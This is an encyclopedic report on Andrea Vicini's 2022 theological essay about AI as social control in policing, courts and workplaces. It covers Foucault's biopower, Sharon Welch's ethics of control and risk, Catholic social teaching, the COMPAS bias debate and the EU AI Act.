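# Andrea Vicini's essay on artificial intelligence and social control

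## The essay, its author and its setting

*Artificial Intelligence and Social Control: Ethical Issues and Theological Resources* is an essay by Andrea Vicini, an Italian physician, Jesuit priest and theologian at Boston College. Vicini argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming a means of social control in ethically problematic ways. Social control here means that states, companies and other institutions steer, sort or restrain people's conduct. His three examples are facial recognition, the justice system and the workplace. The *Journal of Moral Theology*, an academic journal of Catholic ethics, published the essay on 1 April 2022 in a special issue about AI (volume 11, special issue 1, pages 41 to 69). It has a Creative Commons licence, so anyone may copy and share it with credit.

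The full text of Vicini's essay was not available for this report. This account of his argument draws on the journal's record of the essay, which includes nine keywords; the opening of the abstract in a library catalogue; and the summary in the contents list of the special issue, the Journal of Moral Theology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

### Thesis and order of the argument

The first sentence of Vicini's abstract gives his thesis that AI systems are gradually entering society in ways that bring about "forms of social control which are ethically problematic". He needs to support both the claim that these systems control people and the judgement that this control is ethically problematic. Every society controls conduct through law, schooling, custom and police, and much of that control, such as a speed limit, is harmless or welcome. Showing that a camera network or a scoring program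 controls people therefore does not show that anything is wrong with it. Vicini needs a moral standard for that, and he looks for one in the "theological resources" of his subtitle.

The wording also keeps the claim fairly narrow. Vicini criticizes the ways institutions use AI, but he could still accept uses that control nobody and perhaps some forms of control.

The abstract's examples are facial recognition, the justice system and workplaces, in that order. Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images to identify someone or confirm who they are. In the justice system, the best-known application is the risk assessment tool, a program that scores how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Facial recognition is a technique that a police force, a shop or an airport can adopt, while courts and workplaces are settings in which many techniques operate.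 Courts can also imprison people, whereas employers can discipline or dismiss them. An argument that covers all three examples needs a fairly general idea of control that does not depend on physical restraint or the state.

Four of the essay's nine keywords name its subject and cases, and the other five name the ideas Vicini applies to them. Two of these ideas come from the French philosopher Michel Foucault: biopower, or power that works by measuring, managing and optimizing the lives of bodies and populations, and biopolitics, the politics through which such power operates. Another two are an ethic of control, which equates responsible action with securing a desired outcome, and a contrasting ethic of risk, which holds that people should act together for justice without a guarantee of success. The fifth is Catholic social teaching. Foucault's concepts help to describe how a kind of power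 works, and a reader can accept that description without drawing a moral conclusion from it. The two ethics and Catholic social teaching concern how people ought to respond. In its summary, the Journal of Moral Theology calls all five ideas "multiple ethical resources" for a critical analysis of AI's growing presence in society.

### An essay from before ChatGPT

The essay appeared eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Many readers have since come to think of AI mainly as software that writes, draws and converses. Vicini's examples are older kinds of systems, which classify, score and monitor people. A facial recognition system returns a match or a non-match. A risk assessment tool turns facts about a defendant into a number or a category. Workplace monitoring software records what employees do and may rate them on it.

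All of these systems process information about a person who is usually not their user. People choose to consult a chatbot, but a passer-by does not choose to have their face scanned by a camera and may never learn of it, and a defendant seldom picks the program that scores them. This difference explains why an ethicist writing in 2022 would focus on control, while a later writer on chatbots might begin with deception, dependence or the loss of skills. Because the essay is not about generative AI, its argument can only be judged on the systems it discusses, which police forces, courts and employers still use.

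### Andrea Vicini

Vicini came to AI from medicine and genetics. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), he earned his medical degree at the University of Bologna in 1986 and completed a specialization in paediatrics there in 1991. He joined the Jesuits, a Catholic religious order, in 1987 and became a priest in 1996. In a profile that Boston College (2012) published soon after he joined its School of Theology and Ministry, Vicini linked his wish to be a doctor with a deformity of his left hand, which he said had helped him "feel close to people in need".

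Vicini's first doctorate in theology, at Boston College in 2000, was on the ethics of genetic technology, with the Human Genome Project as its case. His second, at the Pontifical Faculty of Theology of Southern Italy in Naples in 2007, was on the moral problems of human genetic information. Both dissertations used the idea of the common good, roughly the social conditions that allow everyone to flourish. He taught in Naples from 2000 to 2011 and for several of those years sat on the ethics committee of a local health authority. At Boston College he has held the Michael P. Walsh chair in bioethics since 2019 and led the theology department since 2022.

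Since 2018, he has also co-chaired Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church, an international network of scholars in the field. According to Boston College, the network's 2010 meeting in Trent, Italy, which Vicini helped to organize, drew 600 ethicists from 72 countries.

AI is one of Vicini's later subjects. The 2012 profile lists research interests ranging from reproductive technologies to the environment, but not AI. His current faculty page at Boston College includes AI among his interests and lists a 2020 article on the bioethics of AI in healthcare. The lectures he lists for 2020 and 2021 are close to the essay's subject. In September 2020 he spoke on AI and healthcare practice at an online seminar of Santa Clara University and the Pontifical Council for Culture, then the Vatican's department for cultural affairs. A day later he gave a paper at Boston College on "Artificial Intelligence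 within Society". In November 2021 he lectured at a Duquesne University event called "Biometric Justice" on Catholic contributions to the debate over biometrics, which means identifying people by bodily traits such as the face. Two weeks later he spoke to a computer science class on computer vision, the branch of AI that includes facial recognition.

Vicini was interested in Foucault long before he wrote this essay. In April 1999 he gave a critical paper on genetics at a colloquium in Caen, France, on Foucault and medicine. Two years later he lectured in Caserta on autonomy, biopower and the common good as rival ethical approaches, and in 2010 he wrote a short article, "Biopotere" (Biopower), for the Italian journal *Aggiornamenti Sociali*. Biopower, one of the essay's keywords, is thus a concept he had been applying to medicine and genetics for more than twenty years. Extending it to AI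 seems reasonable, since genetic and face databases both turn bodies into records that an institution can search. It is harder to say whether the concept fits courtrooms and warehouses equally well.

### Theological ethics and Catholic social teaching

Vicini works in theological ethics, which many Catholics call moral theology. It is the study of right action and good character, and it draws on a religious tradition as well as on reason and experience. It shares most of its questions with philosophical ethics, and its practitioners use philosophical arguments freely, but they differ from philosophers in what else they accept as evidence. In the Boston College profile, Vicini said the field draws on the tradition, meaning the insights of theologians past and present, and on the official teaching of the Church. He added "the experience of the people", so that general rules are considered in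 light of people's actual circumstances.

The same profile gives an example of Vicini applying this method to a machine. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (a type of brain scan) can show that some patients whom doctors thought were in a vegetative state are minimally conscious. Vicini began from a Christian understanding of the end of life as a process in which the patient's consciousness, identity and relationships all count. This led him to practical questions about the patient's chance of recovery, who gets good rehabilitation, and what support the family receives. The ethical interest lies largely in what others do to or for patients once the scan has classified them, and much the same can be said of people classified by a risk score.

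Catholic social teaching is the Church's body of teaching on social, economic and political life. Its modern form dates from *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, issued on 15 May 1891. Boston College's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a collection of faculty comments on a later papal letter, calls *Rerum Novarum* foundational. Popes have since added to the teaching, chiefly in encyclicals, which are formal letters to the Church and often to the wider public. It applies a few principles, including human dignity and the common good. Laracy, Kirova and colleagues, who apply the teaching to AI, describe it as a "coherent, integrated, and non-utilitarian vision". A utilitarian judges a policy by the sum of its good and bad effects. On the Catholic view, a policy can raise that sum and still wrong somebody, so evidence that a surveillance system reduces crime would not settle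 whether a city may use it.

This teaching has authority for Catholics, but the degree varies. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, asked the faithful for a "religious submission" of mind and will to the pope's ordinary teaching, which is a serious demand but a lesser one than the assent of faith they owe to defined dogma. Within the social teaching, moral principles bind more strongly than judgements about how to apply them, because those judgements depend on facts that Church leaders may get wrong. The United States bishops applied this distinction to their own 1983 letter on nuclear weapons.

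A theologian's essay does not have the authority of Church teaching, even when the theologian is a priest. Vicini can appeal to that teaching, but his reading of what it implies for facial recognition is a scholar's argument, and a Catholic who finds it weak can say so without dissenting from the Church. Readers outside the Church can also judge the argument, although they will want reasons for its principles as well.

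### The special issue of 2022

The essay belongs to a collection that Matthew Gaudet and Brian Patrick Green edited at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley. Gaudet lectures there in engineering ethics, and Green directs technology ethics at its Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. They began work on the collection more than three years before publication. In the Markkula Center's *Gaudet and Green Co-Edit Special AI Issue* (May 2022), Green said it was needed because the ethical issues around AI had become very important and "almost no one in Catholic moral theology is working on them". Gaudet spoke of a duty to make complex ethical discussion digestible for the "ethical layperson", someone without a doctorate in philosophy or theology.

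Green made his remark while presenting a volume he had edited, without a count to support it. The contents list still gives it some support. Fourteen people wrote the issue, and four of the seven single-author essays are by scholars who also took part in its long group discussion, as would be expected in a small field. Vicini therefore had few Catholic predecessors on AI to build on or argue with, which may be one reason he drew on a French philosopher and on older debates in Christian ethics.

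Gaudet (2022) introduces the field's terms and concepts in *An Introduction to the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Vicini's essay is the first single-author study after it. Noreen Herzfeld then asks whether lethal autonomous weapons can satisfy the conditions of a just war, and Levi Checketts argues that AI research models intelligence on people far removed from the poor. John Slattery draws on the theologian M. Shawn Copeland to address racism and bias in technology. Roberto Dell'Oro, Jordan Joseph Wales and Mark Graves turn to deeper questions about personhood, meaning and whether a moral machine is possible. Green closes the volume with an interview with Bishop Paul Tighe of the Pontifical Council for Culture and with an epilogue. Like Herzfeld, Checketts and Slattery, Vicini is concerned with what people do to one another with AI, and hardly at all with what an artificial mind would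 be.

The editors illustrated the volume's articles with pictures made by a generative AI system, which applied patterns from classic artworks and natural forms to images of monuments and statues. In a university news item from spring 2022, Gaudet wondered to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics whether the artist was the programmer who built the tool or the two editors who chose its settings, a question that was still a novelty at the time.

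*Artificial Intelligence and Moral Theology* (2022), a conversation about AI between Green, Gaudet, Vicini and eight other philosophers and theologians, runs from page 13 to page 40, just before Vicini's essay. The participants' institutions included Boston College, Laval University in Quebec and Hong Kong Baptist University. Green considered the conversation perhaps the most important piece in the issue, and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics recommended it as the starting point for anyone interested in ethics, AI or religion. The group starts with Christian doctrines, such as creation and the *imago Dei* (the belief that human beings bear the image of God), then discusses the relation of body and mind, followed by moral agency. It then assesses recent technical advances and their uses in different social settings.

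"Technology" and "power" are both keywords of the conversation, along with "relationality" and "person". The abstract presents the work as a joint effort and assigns no position to any one participant, so it cannot serve as evidence of Vicini's personal view of technological power. It does show the views of the group he was working with. The eleven participants end with proposals for the careful implementation of AI in schools, workplaces and society at large, which suggests that they did not want institutions to give the technology up. The workplace is also the last of Vicini's three examples.

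## How AI becomes social control in policing, courts and workplaces

All three of Vicini's examples involve surveillance, which means collecting information about people. Surveillance becomes social control when an institution uses that information to steer, sort or restrain people. A museum that counts its visitors is only watching them, but a shop that uses cameras to identify people it has barred, so that guards can turn them away, is also controlling them.

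Social control is broader than coercion, which requires force or the threat of force. An employer who gives the best shifts to the workers with the highest scores influences how the whole staff behaves without threatening anyone.

Law enforcement is coercive social control, and most people accept it provided that a public law defines the offence in advance, the police have evidence against a particular person, and the suspect can contest that evidence before an independent court. A face search or a risk score can breach these conditions even when the officers and judges using it act in good faith.

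The systems in Vicini's examples mostly control people by sorting them. Bailey, Burkell and Steeves (2020), writing for the Royal Society of Canada, take up the scholar Oscar Gandy's idea of the "panoptic sort", from his 1993 book of that name. Gandy warned that organizations were gathering data from people's daily lives and using it to control their access to goods and services. Police now use such methods to pick suspects out of the general public, and private organizations use them to decide who gets a bank account or a job.

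### Foucault on biopower and biopolitics

Foucault developed these concepts in the 1970s by contrasting modern government with the power of kings. Harcourt (2015), in *Introducing "Society Must Be Defended"*, recalls that Foucault described sovereign power as the power to cause death or let live, and biopolitics as the power to make live and let die. A king exercised sovereign power by executing or sparing his subjects, while a modern state exercises biopolitics by vaccinating people, recording their births and illnesses, and withholding care from some of them.

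In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault described two sides of biopower. Discipline trains individual bodies in places such as barracks, schools and workshops. Biopolitics regulates a whole population's rates of birth, illness and death.

In his 1978 lecture course *Security, Territory, Population*, Foucault treats power as a set of mechanisms and procedures, not as a substance that someone has. In the opening lecture, he announces a study of what he had called, "somewhat vaguely, bio-power", meaning the mechanisms that make the basic biological features of human beings an object of political strategy.

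Foucault used theft to show how discipline and security differ from law. A legal code forbids theft and sets a penalty. Under discipline, officials also supervise the thief and try to reform him. Under what Foucault called security, they use statistics to estimate how much theft is normal and what it would cost to suppress, then try to keep it within tolerable limits. He drew a similar contrast with disease. Medieval towns shut lepers out, and plague regulations confined residents to their homes under inspection. Eighteenth-century campaigns against smallpox relied instead on calculations of who was likely to catch the disease, die of it or benefit from inoculation.

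Vicini's three cases fit this scheme unevenly. A risk score belongs with security, since it reflects how often police rearrested other people with similar records. Workplace monitoring is mostly discipline. Facial recognition combines the two because it uses a bodily trait to find one person within a population. Strictly defined, biopower concerns life and health. It therefore explains more about a face database than about a warehouse's hourly targets, unless one broadens the term to include any use of numbers to manage people.

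In *Artificial Intelligence Law through the Lens of Michel Foucault*, Tuset Varela (2024) applies the concept of biopower broadly, with predictive policing in the United States and China's social credit system as case studies. He also argues that AI strains traditional legal ideas of responsibility. Vicini's essay covers police, courts and employers, and its keywords include biopower and biopolitics, which suggests that he reads these terms in a similarly broad way.

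The concept also bears on race. According to Harcourt, three concepts structure Foucault's 1976 lectures: race war, biopolitics and modern racism. Foucault thought that racism allows a state that claims to foster life to divide its population and expose part of it to death. An algorithm with a higher error rate for one group is far less serious, but it can also benefit a population while harming some of its members. Other writers provide evidence on whether AI systems do this in each of Vicini's examples.

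### Facial recognition and the police

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to others on file. The software reports a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. After a crime, investigators may run a still from a recording against a database. Police can also point a live camera at a street and compare everyone who passes with a watchlist.

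In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing $3,800 worth of watches from a shop. Bailey and colleagues recount that the Michigan State Police had matched his face to a grainy image of another African American man from the shop's camera. Officers handcuffed Williams in front of his family, took his fingerprints and a DNA sample, and interrogated him. Police held him for nearly thirty hours, according to Church Life Journal's *The Application of Bernard Lonergan's Cognitional Structure in Ethical AI*. A court dismissed the case two weeks later at the prosecution's request. Williams later wondered how to tell his young daughters that the computer was mistaken and the police "listened to it anyway".

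The police made the more serious mistake by treating a match from a grainy still, which is at best a lead, as grounds for an arrest. Three years later, Detroit police made a similar mistake with Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Inquest's *Carceral AI is here. It's time to fight back* describes how they held her for eleven hours over a robbery and carjacking she knew nothing about, after software matched her face with gas station footage. Prosecutors dropped the charges a month later, and in September 2025 a federal judge dismissed her lawsuit against the police. Detroit had settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people on a face match alone.

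Two cases cannot show how common such arrests are, and police secrecy makes the total nearly impossible to know, according to Inquest, a magazine that campaigns against mass incarceration. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, and Bailey and colleagues point to many studies that found higher error rates for people of colour. They consider this an injury to dignity, because software that confuses members of a group with one another undermines their individuality. They also distinguish the direct harm to Williams from structural harm to whole groups, which occurs when many such systems repeat and magnify old patterns of discrimination.

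Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts when police scan a crowd, because innocent people far outnumber wanted ones. If cameras scan 50,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people, and the software wrongly matches 0.1% of the others, it will produce about 50 false alerts and at most 10 true ones. At least five out of six alerts will therefore point to the wrong person.

Defenders of the technology reply that better accuracy would remove the problem, and accuracy has improved a great deal. If the false-match rate in the illustration falls to 0.01%, the false alerts drop to about five. London's Metropolitan Police reported an even lower rate for the year to September 2025, with 10 false alerts from more than three million faces, or fewer than one for every 50,000. Eight of those 10 alerts concerned Black people, which is a worrying share, although ten cases are too few to establish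 a rate. On these figures, false alerts are no longer a strong argument against the best live systems, but they remain a concern where images are poor, thresholds are badly chosen or officers skip the checking.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute asks what would still be frightening about a surveillance system that never made a mistake. One answer is that people change their behaviour when they believe the police can identify them, and may stay away from a demonstration even if no officer ever misuses the footage. Another is that, according to the republican tradition in political philosophy, a person is unfree whenever somebody else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. Perfect accuracy would increase such power. On this view the remedy is to limit what police may search for and make them answer for each search, so an accurate system under strict legal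 control could be acceptable.

Police use of AI has spread since Vicini wrote. Inquest reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) increasingly relies on apps such as Mobile Fortify to track and identify people, and that police and other agencies also use face search products on protesters and activists. France legalized algorithmic analysis of security video for the 2024 Paris Olympics, according to a Books and Ideas (2026) review of Félix Tréguer's book *Technopolice*. The law allows software to look for events such as crowd surges or abandoned bags, but not to recognize faces. Police can use such a system to steer a crowd without identifying anyone, so a ban on facial recognition alone would not affect it.

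### Risk scores in court

Risk assessment tools are much older than modern AI. Parole boards in the United States used actuarial versions in the 1930s. The best-known recent tool is COMPAS, which Northpointe (now Equivant) developed. It combines a defendant's criminal record with answers to a questionnaire and gives a score from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of a new arrest. Race is not an input. Judges may see the score when they decide on bail or a sentence.

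In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters checked which of these people the police had arrested again within two years. The table shows their main results, with medium and high scores grouped as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
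| Scored higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the second row, which shows that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe pointed to the last row, where Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at nearly the same rate, so in the company's view the tool treated both groups alike.

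Both sides' figures were correct and are consistent with each other. Of 100 Black defendants, 51 had a new arrest, and COMPAS correctly flagged about 37 of them. Since 63% of its flags were correct, it also wrongly flagged about 22 people, or 45% of the 49 who had no new arrest. Of 100 white defendants, 39 had a new arrest. COMPAS correctly flagged about 20 of them and wrongly flagged another 14 people, or 23% of the 61 who had no new arrest.

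In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova put this relation into a general formula:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of a group with a new arrest, v is the share of flagged people with a new arrest, and m is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool failed to flag. If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false-positive rates must differ unless the tool predicts perfectly. Greater accuracy shrinks the gap, but someone still has to make a moral choice about which kind of equality matters most.

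The figure for p is open to question because an arrest is not the same as a crime. Bailey and colleagues describe how predictive policing sends more officers to poorer and racialized neighbourhoods, where they detect minor offences that would go unnoticed elsewhere. The resulting arrests become data for the next prediction. Inquest reports that an activist group found that a fifth of the people labelled "chronic offenders" by LASER, a Los Angeles police program, had no earlier contact with the police. Nearly half were Black, although fewer than one in ten of the city's residents are.

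Human judges are biased too, and Chouldechova's formula applies to their predictions as much as to a program's. Judges also predict poorly. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions with data from New York City and estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of people in jail before trial by up to 42% without any increase in crime. Investigators can also audit a scoring program more easily than a judge's reasoning, as ProPublica's work shows.

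Results in actual courtrooms are less encouraging because the tools usually advise judges rather than replace them. Virginia judges who used a risk tool gave harsher sentences to young and Black defendants than to older and white defendants with the same score, according to Inquest. Pennsylvania spent nearly ten years on a tool meant to steer more people away from prison, but it had no effect on sentencing. Human bias is a good reason to study and correct judges' decisions, but it does not show that adding a score will help. A score can also be harder to challenge than a judge's stated reasons because companies often protect their software as a trade secret.

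Another complaint would remain even if the tools were accurate and fair between groups. Inquest objects to sentences that depend on someone's age, gender and education, none of which is an offence. Tafani, in *Do AI systems have politics?*, sees predictive optimization, which means making decisions about individuals from statistical forecasts, as a move away from the rule of law. Scoring people treats them as examples of a type, although the law treats them as able to choose what they do next. This complaint is stronger for sentencing than for bail, because a sentence is mainly a response to what a person has done, while a bail decision always involves a forecast, even when a judge has no tool.

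### Algorithmic management at work

Algorithmic management means using software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, tracking workers and rating them. A ride-hailing app offers trips to drivers and may suspend those with low ratings. In a warehouse, handheld scanners record how long each item takes, and a program compares each worker's pace with a target.

Foucault's account of discipline fits this case closely. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he discussed the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates cannot tell whether a guard in the central tower is watching, so they come to supervise themselves. A driver who knows that every journey counts toward a rating is in a similar position, even though there is no guard or tower.

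OECD economists Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries for *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025). They found that 90% of firms in the United States had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Managers often said the tools improved their decisions, but many also had worries, including unclear accountability, software whose logic they could not easily follow, and poor protection of workers' health.

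The survey counts simple scheduling programs along with intrusive monitoring, so its 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten American firms watch their staff closely. The respondents were also managers, not the workers under them, who may view the tools less favorably. The managers' doubts therefore carry more weight. If a manager cannot follow the reasoning behind a rating, the worker has nobody to contest it with.

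Software that records every minute of a shift leaves workers less room to use their own judgement about pace and method, even if it rates everyone by the same rule. A human supervisor sees only part of a shift and can take account of a bad back or a jammed conveyor. Human managers also have favourites and prejudices, however, so consistent software might treat some workers better. Unlike defendants in court, workers can leave, but this helps them less when other employers use similar systems. Vicini was still concerned with such matters in 2026, when he told Boston College that Pope Leo XIV was right to promote the dignity of work in the digital transition.

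### The European Union's limits

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates all three of Vicini's examples. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. Police normally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority, and their country must have a law allowing the practice. Books and Ideas emphasizes how numerous the exceptions are. The exceptions limit whom police may look for, but a camera still has to scan everyone in a square to find one person.

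The Act also bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers can still use software to measure how fast people work. In criminal justice, the Act forbids using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but it allows tools that support a human assessment based on facts about actual criminal activity.

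Most police, court and workplace systems not covered by these bans count as "high-risk". Their makers and users will have duties concerning data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in Vicini's examples, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

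The delay matters for cases like Robert Williams's. Police found him by comparing a recorded image with a database, and the ban on live recognition does not cover such searches. The Act will forbid police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based only on such a match, but this rule is among those postponed to December 2027.

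## The ethic of control, the ethic of risk and Catholic social teaching

Lawmakers can ban some uses of AI and postpone rules on others, as the European Union has done, but citizens still need a moral standard for judging those decisions and guidance on how to act where the law offers none. Among Vicini's keywords, Catholic social teaching mainly addresses the first need, and the contrast between an ethic of control and an ethic of risk mainly addresses the second.

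### Sharon Welch's two ethics

The terms "ethic of control" and "ethic of risk" almost certainly come from the American theologian Sharon Welch, who contrasts the two in *A Feminist Ethic of Risk* (1990, revised 2000). This attribution is an inference, because Vicini lists them as keywords without crediting anyone. Theologians had long been familiar with the terms. In 1993, *Koinonia*, a graduate journal at Princeton Theological Seminary, carried one article on Welch and another contrasting an "ethic of risk" with an "ethic of faithfulness". According to Bartlett's *Of Resistance and Risk, Community and Kin* (2025), Welch wrote in her revised edition that she would now drop the word "feminist", which leaves the name Vicini uses, because she had found parts of the same ethic among African American ethicists and novelists.

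Birden (2002), in *Re-Thinking Resistance*, describes the ethic of control, which focuses on securing outcomes, as a belief in complete control over events and in quick, predictable responses. Welch developed her criticism during the Cold War, when governments seeking absolute security had built nuclear arsenals that could destroy everyone. She also blamed this outlook for the justification of slavery and the Holocaust. That claim is sweeping, since greed and hatred played a large part in both.

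The same outlook can discourage people who oppose injustice. *Solidarity and Risk in Welch's Feminist Ethics* (Gunzenhauser, 2002) explains that if they aim at "final, complete victory", any smaller gain looks like failure. Critics could dismiss the peace movement because the nuclear powers had not disarmed, and activists despaired. Welch saw this despair mainly in the white middle class. In a passage quoted in Patheos' *Risking together*, she observes that people who already have interesting work, good healthcare and decent housing find it easier to give up on long-term change. Something similar may be true of people whom software rarely misidentifies, since they risk little by calling the spread of surveillance inevitable.

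Welch found an alternative to the ethic of control in novels by African American women, including Toni Morrison and Paule Marshall, whose characters resist racism without expecting to end it. Bartlett lists three elements of the resulting ethic of risk. First, Welch redefines responsible action as "the creation of a matrix of further resistance", which means that people should make life fairer now and leave others better able to keep resisting. Second, they should decide what to do by talking and working with others in a community. Third, they should take risks strategically. Welch judges an action by what it adds to the community's imagination and courage, and does not consider it better for being dangerous.

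Sharon Welch uses Paule Marshall's novel *The Chosen Place, the Timeless People* to show how good intentions fail when people will not risk their own comfort. Harriet, a well-meaning American, joins a development project on a Caribbean island but turns away when the islanders express their pain and anger about slavery and poverty. The islanders have little reason to trust her because she can leave and they cannot. A software company would repeat her mistake if it consulted a heavily policed neighbourhood about a new tool and stopped holding meetings once the residents became angry.

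Welch's readers disagree about how much she hopes for. Gunzenhauser thinks she replaces the hope of victory with a more modest hope for conditions that might make later victories possible. Birden replies that Welch never gives up the goal of transforming society and only doubts that anyone can do it quickly or completely. On Gunzenhauser's reading, opponents of facial recognition might be content with tighter rules and a stronger movement, while on Birden's they could welcome the rules and still aim to abolish the cameras.

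A campaign in Serbia shows what this can involve. The SHARE Foundation (2024), a digital rights group, spent nearly five years opposing face recognition in Belgrade. In that time it dealt with three interior ministers, and the government withdrew two draft laws. A later government could draft a third, so anyone who wanted a guarantee would call the result a failure. Welch, however, would also count the alliances and experience that campaigners gained.

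### Other meanings of risk

"Risk" means something different in "risk assessment tool" than in Welch's "ethic of risk". Jonker, who writes about firms and development agencies in poorer countries, calls a decision risky if it has some probability of leading to an outcome worse than a chosen baseline. By this definition, he notes, almost any decision is risky. A court's scoring program estimates the probability of one such outcome, with the defendant as the supposed source of danger, so that officials can prevent it. In Welch's terms, this practice is closer to an ethic of control.

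Risk-based regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. It treats the software as the source of danger, which is better for the defendant, but regulators still try to predict and contain harm.

Welch is concerned with the risks people accept when they act for justice. A warehouse worker who organizes colleagues against a monitoring system may lose shifts and change nothing. Welch's ethic allows the worker to cite error rates or campaign for a stricter AI Act, but it implies that the worker need not wait for proof that the campaign will succeed.

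### From criticism to an alternative

Vicini's abstract gives the start of his argument, and his keywords indicate where it leads. The steps in between, set out below, are reconstructed mostly from Welch.

1. AI systems are bringing about forms of social control.
2. These forms of control are ethically problematic. Vicini makes both of these claims himself.
3. Institutions adopt such systems because they equate responsible action with securing an outcome, such as less crime or faster work. This premise is a reconstruction, and the argument needs it to connect AI with the ethic of control.
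4. Nobody can fully secure such outcomes, and those who try harm other people, especially people with little power. Welch argues this about war and racism. Its extension to AI is a reconstruction.
5. People should resist injustice even when they cannot be sure of success. This is Welch's view, and Vicini's use of her terms suggests that he shares it.
6. People should therefore respond to AI-based control by acting together for justice without a guarantee of success. This conclusion is the ethic of risk applied to AI.

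The third premise is the weakest. A police chief may buy face matching software hoping to solve a few more burglaries, without aiming for perfect security. The premise fits better where officials treat every failure as a reason to collect more data, or where a company sets targets for each minute of a shift. Vicini would have to show which institutions reason this way, because buying the software does not prove that they do.

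The fourth premise also needs a limit. Vicini trained as a paediatrician, and paediatricians are right to try to secure an outcome when they calculate a dose. Welch's criticism is therefore strongest against people who equate responsibility with control and stop listening to those affected once they have a method that seems to work.

Even if all the premises are true, an ethic of risk is only one possible response. A city could instead keep its software and add independent audits, appeals and a requirement for a court's permission before each search. Vicini could reply that institutions seldom adopt such safeguards until people campaign for them, often without knowing whether they will succeed. On that view, people still need good rules, and the ethic of risk explains how they obtain them.

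The reconstruction also suggests why Vicini uses both Foucault and Welch. Welch drew on Foucault and likened the ethic of control to the management of human life he had described, so biopower and the ethic of control are related ideas. Foucault called his own view of resistance a "hyper- and pessimistic activism," in which people must decide each day which danger most needs their attention. Birden finds this close to Welch's ethic but considers Welch more practical. Foucault's later ethics concerns a person's relationship with the self, whereas Welch thought nobody can be moral alone. Welch's emphasis on acting with others is more useful for a problem such as workplace monitoring, which one employee can rarely change.

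### What Catholic social teaching adds

Under an ethic of risk, people should work for justice, but the ethic does not define in detail what justice requires. Catholic social teaching provides more detail. Vicini's keyword covers the whole tradition rather than a particular principle. The common good probably matters to him, as it was central to both his dissertations, and he has since spoken about the dignity of work. Catholics usually apply at least four other principles to social questions.

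Human dignity is the worth each person has regardless of ability, usefulness or conduct. Catholics derive it from the belief that God made human beings in his image. Dignity supports a defendant's claim to hear reasons that concern his or her own actions, even if a secret score would predict better. Some uses of scores are still compatible with dignity, as when a hospital ranks patients by urgency to treat each of them properly.

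Safety from crime is one of the social conditions that make up the common good, which gives a city a moral reason to consider AI that helps the police. Freedom to meet and protest is another such condition, so better crime figures alone do not show that a camera network serves the common good.

In 1987 Pope John Paul II described solidarity as a firm and persevering determination to commit oneself to the common good. Solidarity gives people for whom facial recognition works well a reason to care about those it misidentifies. Welch also values solidarity but has a more practical idea of how it begins. Gunzenhauser reports that Welch thinks people divided by large differences should first do basic work together, such as cooking or building houses, and then criticize each other's views. Welch does not expect them to reach a consensus.

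Subsidiarity, which Pope Pius XI set out in 1931, means that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself, and should help when the smaller one cannot. For example, a warehouse team that can arrange its own breaks should not have to follow a timetable set by software at head office. The principle can also favour national or European regulation, because few towns could audit a multinational company's software.

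The preferential option for the poor, a phrase that spread from Latin America in the 1970s, means judging a policy first by its effects on those with the least money and power. This changes which evidence matters most, because a good average result can hide serious harm to a small group. Warner (2026) finds that AI's expansion has created problems that disproportionately affect vulnerable and marginalized people. In *Battling AI Bias*, DeCosse and Raicu suggest that Catholics approach AI bias through the theologian Kristin Heyer's idea of "multivalent structural sin". Structural sin is injustice that institutions and habits sustain even when few people involved intend it. The term fits a wrongful arrest in which the programmer, the analyst and the officer each contributed a little to the harm.

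The dignity of work concerns the person who does the job as well as what the job produces. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II argued that work exists for the person and not the person for work. An employer therefore cannot justify a monitoring system by higher output alone, and would also have to ask whether workers can still use their skill and judgement and whether they had any say in the system.

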